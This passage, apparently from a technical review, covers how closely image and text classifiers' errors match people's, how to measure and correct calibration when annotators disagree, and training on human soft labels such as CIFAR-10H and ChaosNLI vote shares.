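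*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) turned image generators into classifiers that match people much more closely. The method adds noise to a picture and has the generator restore it once for each category, as "a bad photo of" that category. The chosen category is the one whose restored version is closest to the original. The table compares two generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, with other models. Error consistency is averaged over all 17 sets.

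| | Chooses shape over texture | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 21% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.18 |
| CLIP, which matches pictures to text | 57% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 |

Noise made ResNet-50 rely far more on shape without making its errors more human, so one human-like trait doesn't guarantee another. The generators also differ from the other models in size, training data and image resolution. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make the comparison imperfect, and that the method is too slow for practical use.

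Image resolution strongly affects how closely a model's errors match people's. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) shrank pictures in the same way before giving them to a version of CLIP, and its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures raised it to 0.37, well above Imagen, without using a generator. They describe this as halving the remaining gap to people, which would put people's consistency with each other at about 0.43. Chang Ortega and colleagues put it at about 0.39.

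Blur probably helps because the participants who supplied the human answers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and at that speed the eye and early visual system pass on mostly coarse detail. Wolff and colleagues also chose the amount of blur that gave the best score on this benchmark. A reviewer who studies a scan for a minute may make different errors from someone who glimpses it, so these scores may not apply to careful checking.

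Learning to generate pictures may still help a little. Chang Ortega and colleagues compared networks that differed only in how they balanced the two tasks. Networks trained on a mixture also had higher error consistency with people than those trained on either task alone, though lower than Imagen's.

Small differences between models in these scores mean little. Klein and colleagues calculated margins of error for 52 models on the same benchmark and found that no model was clearly separated from its neighbours in the ranking. The gap between people and models was still clear. But part of any gap can come from a difference in accuracy, since two observers with very different accuracies can't have high error consistency.

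Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made the comparison fairer by grouping distortions by how hard they are for people. Vision-language models had the most consistently human-like errors, but no model came close to agreeing with people as consistently as people agree with each other. Some models picked wrong answers much like people's on moderately difficult pictures. Greater accuracy doesn't reliably close such gaps. Athreya (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on tasks such as finding the odd one out by colour, and several leading commercial models matched people less well than their benchmark accuracy would suggest.

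### Would human-like errors help a checker?

A classifier that makes the same mistakes as people is harder for people to correct. Suppose a person and a classifier are each right on 80% of images, and the person judges every image without seeing the classifier's answer. When the classifier is wrong, the chance that the person is also wrong is $0.2 + 0.8\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa, here measuring how far the two are right and wrong on the same images beyond what chance would produce.

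| Error consistency | Classifier errors on which the person is also wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.31 | 45% |
| 0.37 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

If this classifier's errors became more human-like without it becoming more accurate, the person checking it would be able to catch fewer of them. Chang Ortega and colleagues similarly warn that a human-like model can reproduce human errors and biases. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, when all ten people agreed and a classifier disagreed, almost anyone who looked at the image would have noticed, but a confident classifier gives people no reason to look.

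## What is a calibrated probability when people disagree?

If a calibrated classifier gives a thousand answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 800 should be right. This is clear when someone can find out what each picture shows. When people disagree, "right" could mean agreeing with most people, agreeing with one person picked at random, or matching a fact that none of them could check. A classifier can be well calibrated by one of these standards and badly by another.

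### Measuring and correcting calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, often 15 of them. With $N$ predictions in total and $n_g$ of them in group $g$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{average confidence}_g\right|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 90 right, and another 100 with an average confidence of 0.60 and gets 65 right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05, although the classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that gave each of CIFAR-10's ten categories a probability of 0.1 for every image would be right about a tenth of the time and have an ECE of about zero.

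The most common correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers pick the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled pictures they kept out of training.

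Here is what it does to the blurry photograph from the earlier example, counting only the three categories that people chose:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, $T = 1$ | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Classifier, $T = 2$ | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Classifier, $T = 3$ | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Vote shares | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

No temperature setting makes the classifier's probabilities match the vote shares. Raising the temperature brings the probability for cat closer to the share of people who chose cat, but it also brings the probabilities for dog and deer closer together, and people chose dog six times as often as deer.

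### A perfect match with an error of 0.3

If 100 images each split people 70/30 between two categories, a classifier that reports 0.7 and 0.3 for each image matches people exactly. When the majority label counts as correct, this classifier's accuracy is 100% but its average confidence is 0.7, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3. A classifier that is certain of the majority label every time has an ECE of zero. When one random person's answer counts as correct for each image, both classifiers are right about 70% of the time, so the first has an ECE near zero and the second has an ECE near 0.3.

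| Confidence on every image | ECE against majority labels | ECE against one random person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | about 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | about 0.3 |

If 70% of people would put an item in a particular category, a classifier that gives that category a probability of 70% is correct about what the next person will say. A classifier that gives it 100% is also correct, but about the majority decision of a panel of thousands, which would always choose that category.

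Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the problem with real votes from ChaosNLI in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. ChaosNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for which people judge whether the first sentence makes the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the second says that she is sewing. A hundred people split 35, 31 and 34 across the three options. Disagreement is far more common in ChaosNLI than in CIFAR-10H because ChaosNLI's creators chose pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

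Baan and colleagues used about 1,500 of the pairs to compare RoBERTa, a language model trained for this task, with an imaginary classifier that outputs the vote shares themselves.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation distance from vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

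The perfect match had the worst ECE of the three. It is always right when scored against the majority label, so its ECE is one minus its average confidence. The average majority was therefore about 75%.

Temperature scaling removed almost 80% of RoBERTa's ECE but only about 15% of its distance from the vote shares. It left fewer very bad matches, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. It also overcorrected the entropy of RoBERTa's probabilities, which was typically 0.26 below that of people's answers before scaling and 0.12 above it afterwards. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test pairs, which favours temperature scaling, so the method would probably do no better in ordinary use.

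Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and used those shares as the prediction, to see how close a good predictor could get to the full vote shares. RoBERTa's worst errors were much larger than those of the 20-vote predictions, both before and after temperature scaling. They recommend comparing a classifier's probabilities with the vote shares for each item instead of measuring ECE against majority labels. This requires many votes per item, which most datasets don't have.

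### Scoring against one person's answer

A dataset with one answer per image can still show whether a classifier's probabilities match people's on average, as long as researchers choose the right score. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the real ones. Cross-entropy, also called the log score, is one. Another is the Brier score, which adds up squared differences from the target:

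$$B = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)^2$$

Total variation distance doesn't have this property when the target is a single answer. If a person answers $c$, the distance between the classifier's probabilities and that answer is $1 - p_c$. Averaged over people whose vote shares are $\pi_i$, it is

$$1 - \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i$$

This is lowest when the classifier puts all its probability on the commonest answer. For an image that splits people 70/30, the expected scores are:

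| Probability given to the commoner answer | Brier score | Log score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.30 |

Lower is better in every column, so the honest forecast of 0.7 gets the better Brier and log scores, but a forecast of certainty gets the better total variation distance. Baan and colleagues call total variation distance a proper scoring rule. This is true when the target is the full set of vote shares, as in their work, where each item had 100 votes. An engineer who used it with one label per image would select the most overconfident classifiers.

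### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

Engineers normally fit the temperature to hard labels, and Tao and colleagues examined what happens when those are majority labels. When the classifier's top category for a contested image is the majority label, lowering the temperature pushes that category's probability towards 1, and the cross-entropy against the majority label keeps falling. If the target were the vote shares instead, the cross-entropy would fall only until the probability reached the category's vote share, and then rise. Since all images share one temperature, contested images pull it down when the target is the majority label and up when the target is the vote shares.

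In an invented example with two categories, a classifier is 98% confident about each of 100 images. People agree on 50 of them, and the classifier is right about all 50. People split 70/30 on each of the other 50, and the classifier chooses the majority label on 40. It therefore matches the majority label on 90 images, and a random person would agree with it on an average of $50 + 40 \times 0.7 + 10 \times 0.3 = 81$. Because its confidence is the same on every image, the best temperature lowers that confidence to 0.90 if the target is the majority label, or to 0.81 if the target is a random person's label.

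| Target for fitting | Temperature | Confidence | ECE against individual answers | Brier score against vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.114 |
| Vote shares | 2.7 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.098 |

The higher temperature reduces the ECE to zero, but the confidence is wrong for every image. It should be 1 for the clear images and 0.7 or 0.3 for the contested ones. These errors cancel out in the ECE because all the images fall into the same confidence group. The Brier score includes the error for each image, so it improves much less.

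Tao and colleagues proved that fitting to majority labels leads to a lower temperature than fitting to vote shares, for a group of contested images that all have the same majority label and on which the classifier already gives that label a probability above its vote share. They also proved that, after fitting to majority labels, the gap between confidence and vote share doesn't shrink as people disagree more, and normally grows. This second result assumes that the largest vote share falls as disagreement rises, which is nearly always true, and that the classifier's confidence stays about the same.

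That last assumption is only roughly right, since classifiers tend to be a little less confident on contested images. Lower confidence on harder images would narrow the gap, although Tao and colleagues suggest it would strengthen their result. Their measurements still support the conclusion, because the average gap rose steadily with disagreement in all three combinations of dataset and network they plotted.

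Their artificial dataset, in which one of three clusters of points has labels split 70/30, shows how misleading it can be to check calibration against majority labels. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the network's ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its ECE against labels drawn from the split from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. If the clusters are equally large, a network certain of every majority label would have an ECE of about 10% against the split labels, so the rescaled network was nearly that overconfident. Two other standard corrections produced almost the same result.

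### Fitting to people's answers instead

The remedy is to leave the network unchanged and fit the correction to people's answers. Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, using 5,000 images to fit the correction and 5,000 to evaluate it. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy, with ECE measured against answers from randomly chosen people.

| Correction | Fitted to | ECE | Brier score |
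|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.97% | 0.120 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority labels | 4.29% | 0.112 |
| Temperature scaling | Vote shares | 1.51% | 0.110 |
| Temperature scaling | One random person's answer per image | 1.45% | 0.111 |
| Temperature scaling | Smoothed majority labels | 1.57% | 0.109 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Majority labels | 4.46% | 0.114 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Vote shares | 1.25% | 0.109 |
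| Isotonic regression | Vote shares | 0.72% | 0.115 |

The choice of target mattered much more than the choice of calibration method. Dirichlet calibration lets each category's corrected score depend on the raw scores of all ten categories, which takes 110 adjustable numbers instead of one. This flexibility did not help when the target was majority labels, and neither did a version of temperature scaling that chooses a separate temperature for each image (4.40%).

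One answer per image was as good as all 51, because temperature scaling estimates only one number and the randomness in individual answers averages out over thousands of images. This makes the correction cheap. An organisation could have each image labelled once, by a different randomly chosen person, instead of paying for a panel and discarding the minority votes. About 250 images were enough. Having a single expert label every image would not work, because the temperature would then fit that expert's habits.

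The smoothed majority labels need no extra answers from people. Tao and colleagues calculated how much probability, on average, the classifier gave to categories other than the majority label, and spread that amount evenly over all the categories in the target. The method works if that amount is close to people's average disagreement. In one of their tests on skin images it wasn't, and the ECE fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%, compared with 7.1% when they fitted the temperature to vote shares.

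Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the average share of people who agreed with the classifier on images where it had similar confidence. It had the lowest ECE in the table, but a worse Brier score than ordinary temperature scaling on majority labels. As in the invented example, confidence can be right on average for a group of images even if the probabilities for some of them are wrong.

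The results look even better on medical images. On ISIC 2019 (about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions), fitting to vote shares instead of majority labels cut one network's ECE from 18.7% to 9.8% with temperature scaling and to 8.4% with Dirichlet calibration. On DermaMNIST, which contains very small skin images, temperature scaling alone cut it from 22.3% to 5.1%.

However, Tao and colleagues generated these votes at random from a table of how often doctors confuse each condition with each other one, rather than collecting them from dermatologists. Every image labelled melanoma had a 73% chance of the vote "melanoma" and a 14% chance of "mole", however easy or hard it was to diagnose. The experiment therefore can't show whether a correction gives suitable probabilities for the particular lesions that divide real doctors. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two collections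 of chest X-rays, with several radiologists' answers per image, as a better test.

### Is the effect large or small?

Dogah (2026) measured the same problem in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* and got numbers that look very different. He tested three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. For each, he fitted one temperature to hard labels and another to vote shares, then subtracted the vote-share temperature's Brier score from the hard-label temperature's. The average gap was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for text.

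The two papers' image results agree. Dogah's gap for a ResNet-50 was 0.003, and the difference in Tao and colleagues' table is 0.002 (0.112 against 0.110). The same change of temperature, from 2.03 to 3.18, reduced their network's ECE by 65%, its cross-entropy by 19% and its Brier score by only 2%. The Brier score squares the differences, so small ones have little effect on it. If a classifier with two categories is 0.04 too confident on average, removing the excess everywhere can lower its ECE by 0.04, but lowers its Brier score by only $2 \times 0.04^2$, or about 0.003. Most of the remaining Brier score comes from images whose probabilities are wrong in ways that a single temperature can't fix.

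The gap is larger for text, which makes sense because people disagree much more about ChaosNLI than about CIFAR-10H. It is also harder to interpret, because the two temperatures differ in more than their target. Dogah fitted the hard-label temperature on a separate validation set and the other on half of the contested test items. Even against majority labels, the hard-label temperature was poorly calibrated on the contested items, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.24. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on ChaosNLI items, and their two language models had gaps of only 0.017 and 0.020. The change of target may therefore explain only about 0.02 of Dogah's gap, with the rest due to the change of items or to differences between the models.

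The three models that Dogah tested on the second part of ChaosNLI were also only 50% to 53% accurate, and he treats their results as inconclusive on whether larger models have larger gaps. Without these three models, the average gap for text would be 0.049. The gap was positive in all nine tests, which is not surprising because Dogah chose the second temperature to minimise the Brier score on half of the test items and then compared Brier scores on the other half.

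A correction with a few more adjustable numbers can bring a model's probabilities close to the vote shares. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people find cyberbullying messages, a correction with 12 numbers reduced one measure of distance from the vote shares to 0.233. Training the model on the vote shares as well reduced it only to 0.228.

For a person who checks a system's output, though, it may matter more which cases people would disagree about. Another study of text, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), reports that softening every item's probabilities in the same way can recover the match with vote shares but not the ranking of items by uncertainty. Lowering confidence everywhere leaves the checker with much the same list of doubtful cases as before.

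### When the voters can be wrong

So far the standard has been what people say. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object that Baan and colleagues confuse the share of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. They write about language models, and one example they use is a survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give that answer a probability of 10%.

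The share of people who choose an answer can differ a lot from the probability that the answer is correct, even when nobody is badly misinformed. If 51 independent voters are each right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the correct answer gets about 60% of the votes on average, but the majority is right about 93% of the time. If the vote is 31 to 20 and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority are $1.5^{31-20}$, or about 86 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. A classifier that reported 0.61 for the majority's answer would match the vote share almost exactly but greatly understate the probability that the answer was correct.

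This calculation depends on the voters making independent mistakes and being right more often than not. If something about an image misleads people, so that each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 51 will be wrong about 93% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely. Wagner and Abend accept that the benefit of collecting many judgments depends on the domain.

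Their objection is weaker against ChaosNLI than against medical uses of the same idea. No test can settle whether a woman working at a loom is "sewing", because the answer depends on how people use the word. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) disagrees with the objection, arguing that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept rather than error. That is a good reason to use vote shares when the concept is ambiguous, but a poor one when experts disagree about whether a lesion is cancer.

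Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how to aim for the correct answer with only fallible annotators. Suppose a doctor calls 80% of malignant lesions malignant, and also 10% of benign ones. In a group of lesions of which 70% are malignant, the doctor will say "malignant" for $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 59\%$. A classifier that correctly reports 0.70 for this group would look overconfident by 0.11 when scored against the doctor's answers. Someone who knows the doctor's error rates can undo the distortion:

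$$\frac{0.59 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.70$$

The error rates are usually unknown, but with three or more annotators they can be estimated from how often each combination of answers occurs. This requires the annotators' errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed. The method also assumes that annotators make errors no more often on images where the classifier is unsure, which is doubtful because people and classifiers tend to find some of the same images hard.

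Hanada and Futami found a trade-off between calibration to people's votes and calibration to a dataset's original labels, even on the easy task of telling animals from vehicles. They used CIFAR pictures, each labelled by three people. Fitting a classifier's probabilities to the average votes cut its expected calibration error (ECE) against those votes from 2.8% to 0.45%, but raised its ECE against the original labels. Their correction lowered the ECE against the original labels, but raised the ECE against the votes to 4.3%.

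### Which standard suits a skin lesion?

Dermatology is a good test case because a biopsy can settle some diagnoses, while for others the best available evidence is other doctors' opinions. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which doctors labelled images without being able to question or test the patients. Each doctor gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the image. Evaluations normally combine these lists into one "true" answer.

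Stutz and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty about such an answer. Annotation uncertainty comes from having too few reliable annotations, and more or better annotators would reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the limited information in the photograph. Asking more dermatologists to look at it wouldn't remove this uncertainty, though a biopsy might.

Combining the doctors' answers into one label also affects safety guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a set of possible diagnoses that is supposed to contain the right one a chosen fraction of the time. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz and colleagues (2023) used majority-style labels to calibrate such sets to contain the right skin condition 72% of the time. When they checked the sets against the experts' own annotations, coverage fell short by 10% on average. Drawing labels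 at random from the experts' combined opinions during calibration removed this shortfall.

Newer tests still depend on doctors' opinions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with individual dermatologists, using as the reference the diagnoses of the other dermatologists who saw the same case. Only three dermatologists assessed each case, and only 78 cases met the study's requirements. A model that scores well on such a test agrees with doctors but may still be wrong. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that when annotators are very divided and the reference is their majority label, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

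The right standard depends on what the doctor will use the number for.

| Decision | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| Whether to take a biopsy | The chance that the biopsy would find cancer |
| Whether to ask for a second opinion | The share of dermatologists who would give the same diagnosis |
| Whether to send a case to a panel whose majority decides | The chance that the panel would choose the same diagnosis |

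Majority labels are therefore the right target in the last case, as long as they come from panels of the same size and kind. They also do no harm when people nearly always agree, because the three standards then differ only if everyone makes the same mistake.

Biopsy results are the best target for the first decision, but they are hard to collect from a representative sample of lesions. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a classifier calibrated on those could be miscalibrated on the harmless-looking ones that make up most of a clinic's work. A system could also report two numbers, such as a 30% chance of cancer and an estimate that 80% of dermatologists would call the lesion benign. The 30% chance gives the doctor a reason to take a biopsy, and the 80% estimate means that a colleague's reassurance would be weak evidence against taking one.

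## Does training on people's answers close the gap?

Temperature scaling applies the same rule to every image, so it can't teach a classifier which images people disagree about. Training on people's answers might, because each image can have its own soft label. Networks trained on vote shares do match people's answers better, usually without losing accuracy, but they still fall well short of reproducing them.

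### The first experiments

Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network twice, once on CIFAR-10H's vote shares and once on hard labels. Because CIFAR-10H covers only the CIFAR-10 test set, they trained each network on 9,000 of the 10,000 test pictures and tested it on the 50,000 pictures normally used for training. With so few pictures to learn from, the networks were less accurate than CIFAR-10 classifiers usually are.

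The researchers also tested on pictures increasingly unlike the training ones. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, contains ImageNet photographs of things only loosely related to the training categories, so a zebra counts as a horse and a gazelle as a deer.

| | Hard labels | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
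| Cross-entropy on ImageNet-Far | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Cross-entropy here is measured against the pictures' ordinary labels, not people's votes. Accuracy rose for every network on every test set, but only slightly. The larger fall in cross-entropy fits another of the paper's findings, that networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when wrong and only a little less confident when right.

On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on hard labels did worse than a classifier that gives each of the ten categories a probability of 0.1, which would have a cross-entropy of 2.30. Training on vote shares brought the networks' cross-entropy below 2.30, but they still got almost half of the pictures wrong.

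### Does each picture need its own votes?

Any soft label discourages extreme probabilities, so the improvement might have little to do with people's answers. To check, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on the usual 50,000 pictures and trained them further on CIFAR-10H pictures with different targets. One alternative was mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck has a target of 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. Another gave every picture in a category the same soft label, the average of the votes for that category.

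The table shows cross-entropy with people's vote shares on pictures kept out of training, for three of the eight networks. The lowest possible value is about 0.15.

| Target for further training | ResNet preact | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| One average soft label per category | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Each picture's own vote shares | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
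| Single labels sampled from people's votes | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Mixup, which uses no votes, gave ResNet preact more than 80% of the improvement that vote shares did. Peterson and colleagues write that mixup was less effective than every method using human information, but it beat one of those methods, the category averages, for two of these three networks. It hardly helped PyramidNet, however, so it isn't a dependable substitute for vote shares.

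Replacing the category averages with each picture's own vote shares lowered the cross-entropy by another 0.07 to 0.09, roughly 30% of the total improvement, so information about the particular picture helps a network match people. It helped less with predicting the correct labels for new photographs. On one set of about 2,000, PyramidNet did better after training on category averages (cross-entropy 0.32) than after training on vote shares (0.35). An engineer who cares only about correct labels could probably use the ten category averages, which take far fewer votes to estimate.

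Collecting vote shares for every picture is expensive. Paying CIFAR-10H's participants cost about 39 cents per picture. At that rate, a million photographs would cost about $390,000, and people would take longer to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories than among ten. The researchers suggest collecting votes only for the roughly 30% of pictures that account for most of the disagreement, but someone would first have to find those pictures.

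### Training on one answer at a time

Sampling a new label from the votes each time the network sees a picture works as well as using the vote shares because the average effect is the same. For the blurry cat photograph, the gradient on the cat score is −0.02 when the sampled label is "cat" and 0.98 when it is "dog" or "deer". People chose "cat" 59% of the time, so the average gradient is

$$0.59 \times (-0.02) + 0.41 \times 0.98 \approx 0.39$$

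which is the gradient that the vote shares give.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) confirmed that the two methods perform about equally well and showed that the labels have to keep changing. They trained a network on 8,000 CIFAR-10H pictures for 200 passes. With a new label on every pass, the cross-entropy with people's vote shares was 0.50. It rose to 0.61 when they kept each label for 10 passes and to 0.67 when they kept it for 50, presumably because the network had time to memorise individual answers. A single answer per picture is therefore a poor target for training, although it is enough to fit a temperature.

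However, five simulated votes per picture achieved about three quarters of the improvement that the full votes gave over majority labels. Training on labels sampled from the five votes gave a cross-entropy of 0.56, compared with 0.73 for majority labels and 0.51 for the full votes.

### Label smoothing and distillation

Label smoothing makes soft labels without asking anyone. It takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability away from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ categories:

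$$t_i = (1 - \alpha)\,h_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $h_i$ is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others. With ten categories and $\alpha = 0.1$, every cat picture has a target of 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for everything else. A blurry cat has the same target as a sharp one, and "truck" is as likely as "dog".

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared label smoothing and mixup with training on people's votes. The last column gives the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's probabilities and the entropy of the vote shares.

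| Training target | Cross-entropy with vote shares | Accuracy | Correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.73 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.55 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Vote shares | 0.51 | 86.9% | 0.39 |

Mixup gave the most accurate network, and both mixup and label smoothing brought the probabilities closer to people's overall. But both methods made the network's uncertainty a worse guide to which pictures people disagree about. Only training on people's votes improved this, and the improvement was small. If the network's uncertainty and people's disagreement both followed bell curves, correlations of 0.29 and 0.39 would mean that the network was less certain about the more disputed of two pictures 60% and 63% of the time. Mendes and colleagues found a similar rise when they trained on vote shares.

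Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the vote shares between pictures, and accuracy fell to 12%. They take this as evidence that each picture needs its own votes, but the test can't show that, because it gives a picture of a cat the votes for a truck, which stops the network from learning even the categories. Peterson and colleagues' category averages are a fairer comparison.

Results for text show more clearly where label smoothing fails. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* divides sentence pairs from ChaosNLI into thirds by how much people disagree. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's probabilities, which is lower when the two match more closely.

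| Training target | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing works for the disputed items but makes the model far too unsure about the clear ones. Training on vote shares avoids this trade-off. It also raised the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of people's answers from 0.49 to 0.64, while no amount of smoothing raised it noticeably. The advantage remained when the researchers trained on 80 people's answers and tested on those of 20 others, so the model had not just learned the habits of particular annotators.

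In the same experiments, three people's answers per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in divergence but only 51% of the improvement in correlation. With 20 people, the figures were 94% and 89%. A team that wants to know which cases people would dispute therefore needs more votes per item than one that only wants less extreme probabilities.

Distillation trains a network using another network's probabilities as soft labels. These contain some information about the particular picture, because a network may give "dog" more probability for one cat than for another. But if the first network was trained on hard labels, its probabilities may not reflect which pictures people find doubtful. Peterson and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all eight of their hard-label networks to see how closely such soft labels could match people's votes. The average had a cross-entropy of 0.41 with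 the votes, better than any of the eight alone but worse than the networks trained on votes.

Soft labels can also help a network learn even when they don't reflect human uncertainty. In *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?*, Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a network that learned to recognise all ten handwritten digits from five artificial images with computer-optimised soft labels. Better accuracy after soft-label training is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned how people see the images.

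### Asking each person for probabilities

Researchers can ask a few people how likely they think each answer is, instead of asking fifty people for one answer each. Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller did this in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. They collected about six responses for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, mostly ones that people had disagreed about in CIFAR-10H, and called the result CIFAR-10S (other work calls it CIFAR-S).

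The 248 participants gave probabilities from 0 to 100 for one or two likely categories and ticked any that the picture definitely didn't show. The researchers split the remaining probability among the other categories that the person had not ruled out. For example, if someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, and ruled out everything else except "ship" and "airplane", those two would get 5% each.

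The researchers tested the labels by training three types of network on 7,000 pictures, 900 with soft labels and the rest with hard ones. They then measured the cross-entropy between the networks' predictions and CIFAR-10H's vote shares on 3,000 other pictures.

| Labels for the 900 pictures | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.03 |
| Equal probability for every category | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 people | 1.33 |
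| CIFAR-10S, about 6 people | 1.37 |

Training on probabilities given by six people was about as useful as training on clicks from 51 people. Much of the improvement came from allowing more than one answer for difficult pictures, since labels with no information about the picture produced about 60% of the improvement.

Asking people for probabilities requires fewer people but more labelling time in total. A CIFAR-10S response took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a click in CIFAR-10H, so six responses took about 192 seconds and 51 clicks took about 92. The extra time may still be worthwhile in medicine, where finding six specialists is easier than finding 51. The method's advantage was also clearest when only one or two people labelled each picture.

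Asking people only for their top two categories might work nearly as well. When Collins and colleagues kept only each person's top two and split the probability equally between them, the cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full responses in the same test. That difference is well within the margin of error of about 0.06, although they conclude that the probabilities help. They estimate that six people could name their top two categories in about 77 seconds in total, which would be faster than collecting 51 clicks.

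Label smoothing also performed well, with a cross-entropy of 1.37 and somewhat better calibration than either set of human labels when CIFAR-10H was the standard, though the margins of error overlapped.

### Training on similarity judgments

People can also teach a network which things are alike, without naming any categories. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least belongs. A network can make the same choice from the similarities between its features for the three pictures. If $s_{ab}$ is the similarity between pictures $a$ and $b$, the probability that $c$ is the odd one out is

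$$P(c) = \frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{e^{s_{ab}} + e^{s_{ac}} + e^{s_{bc}}}$$

Suppose a dog and a cat have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a truck. The network then picks the truck with a probability of 79%.

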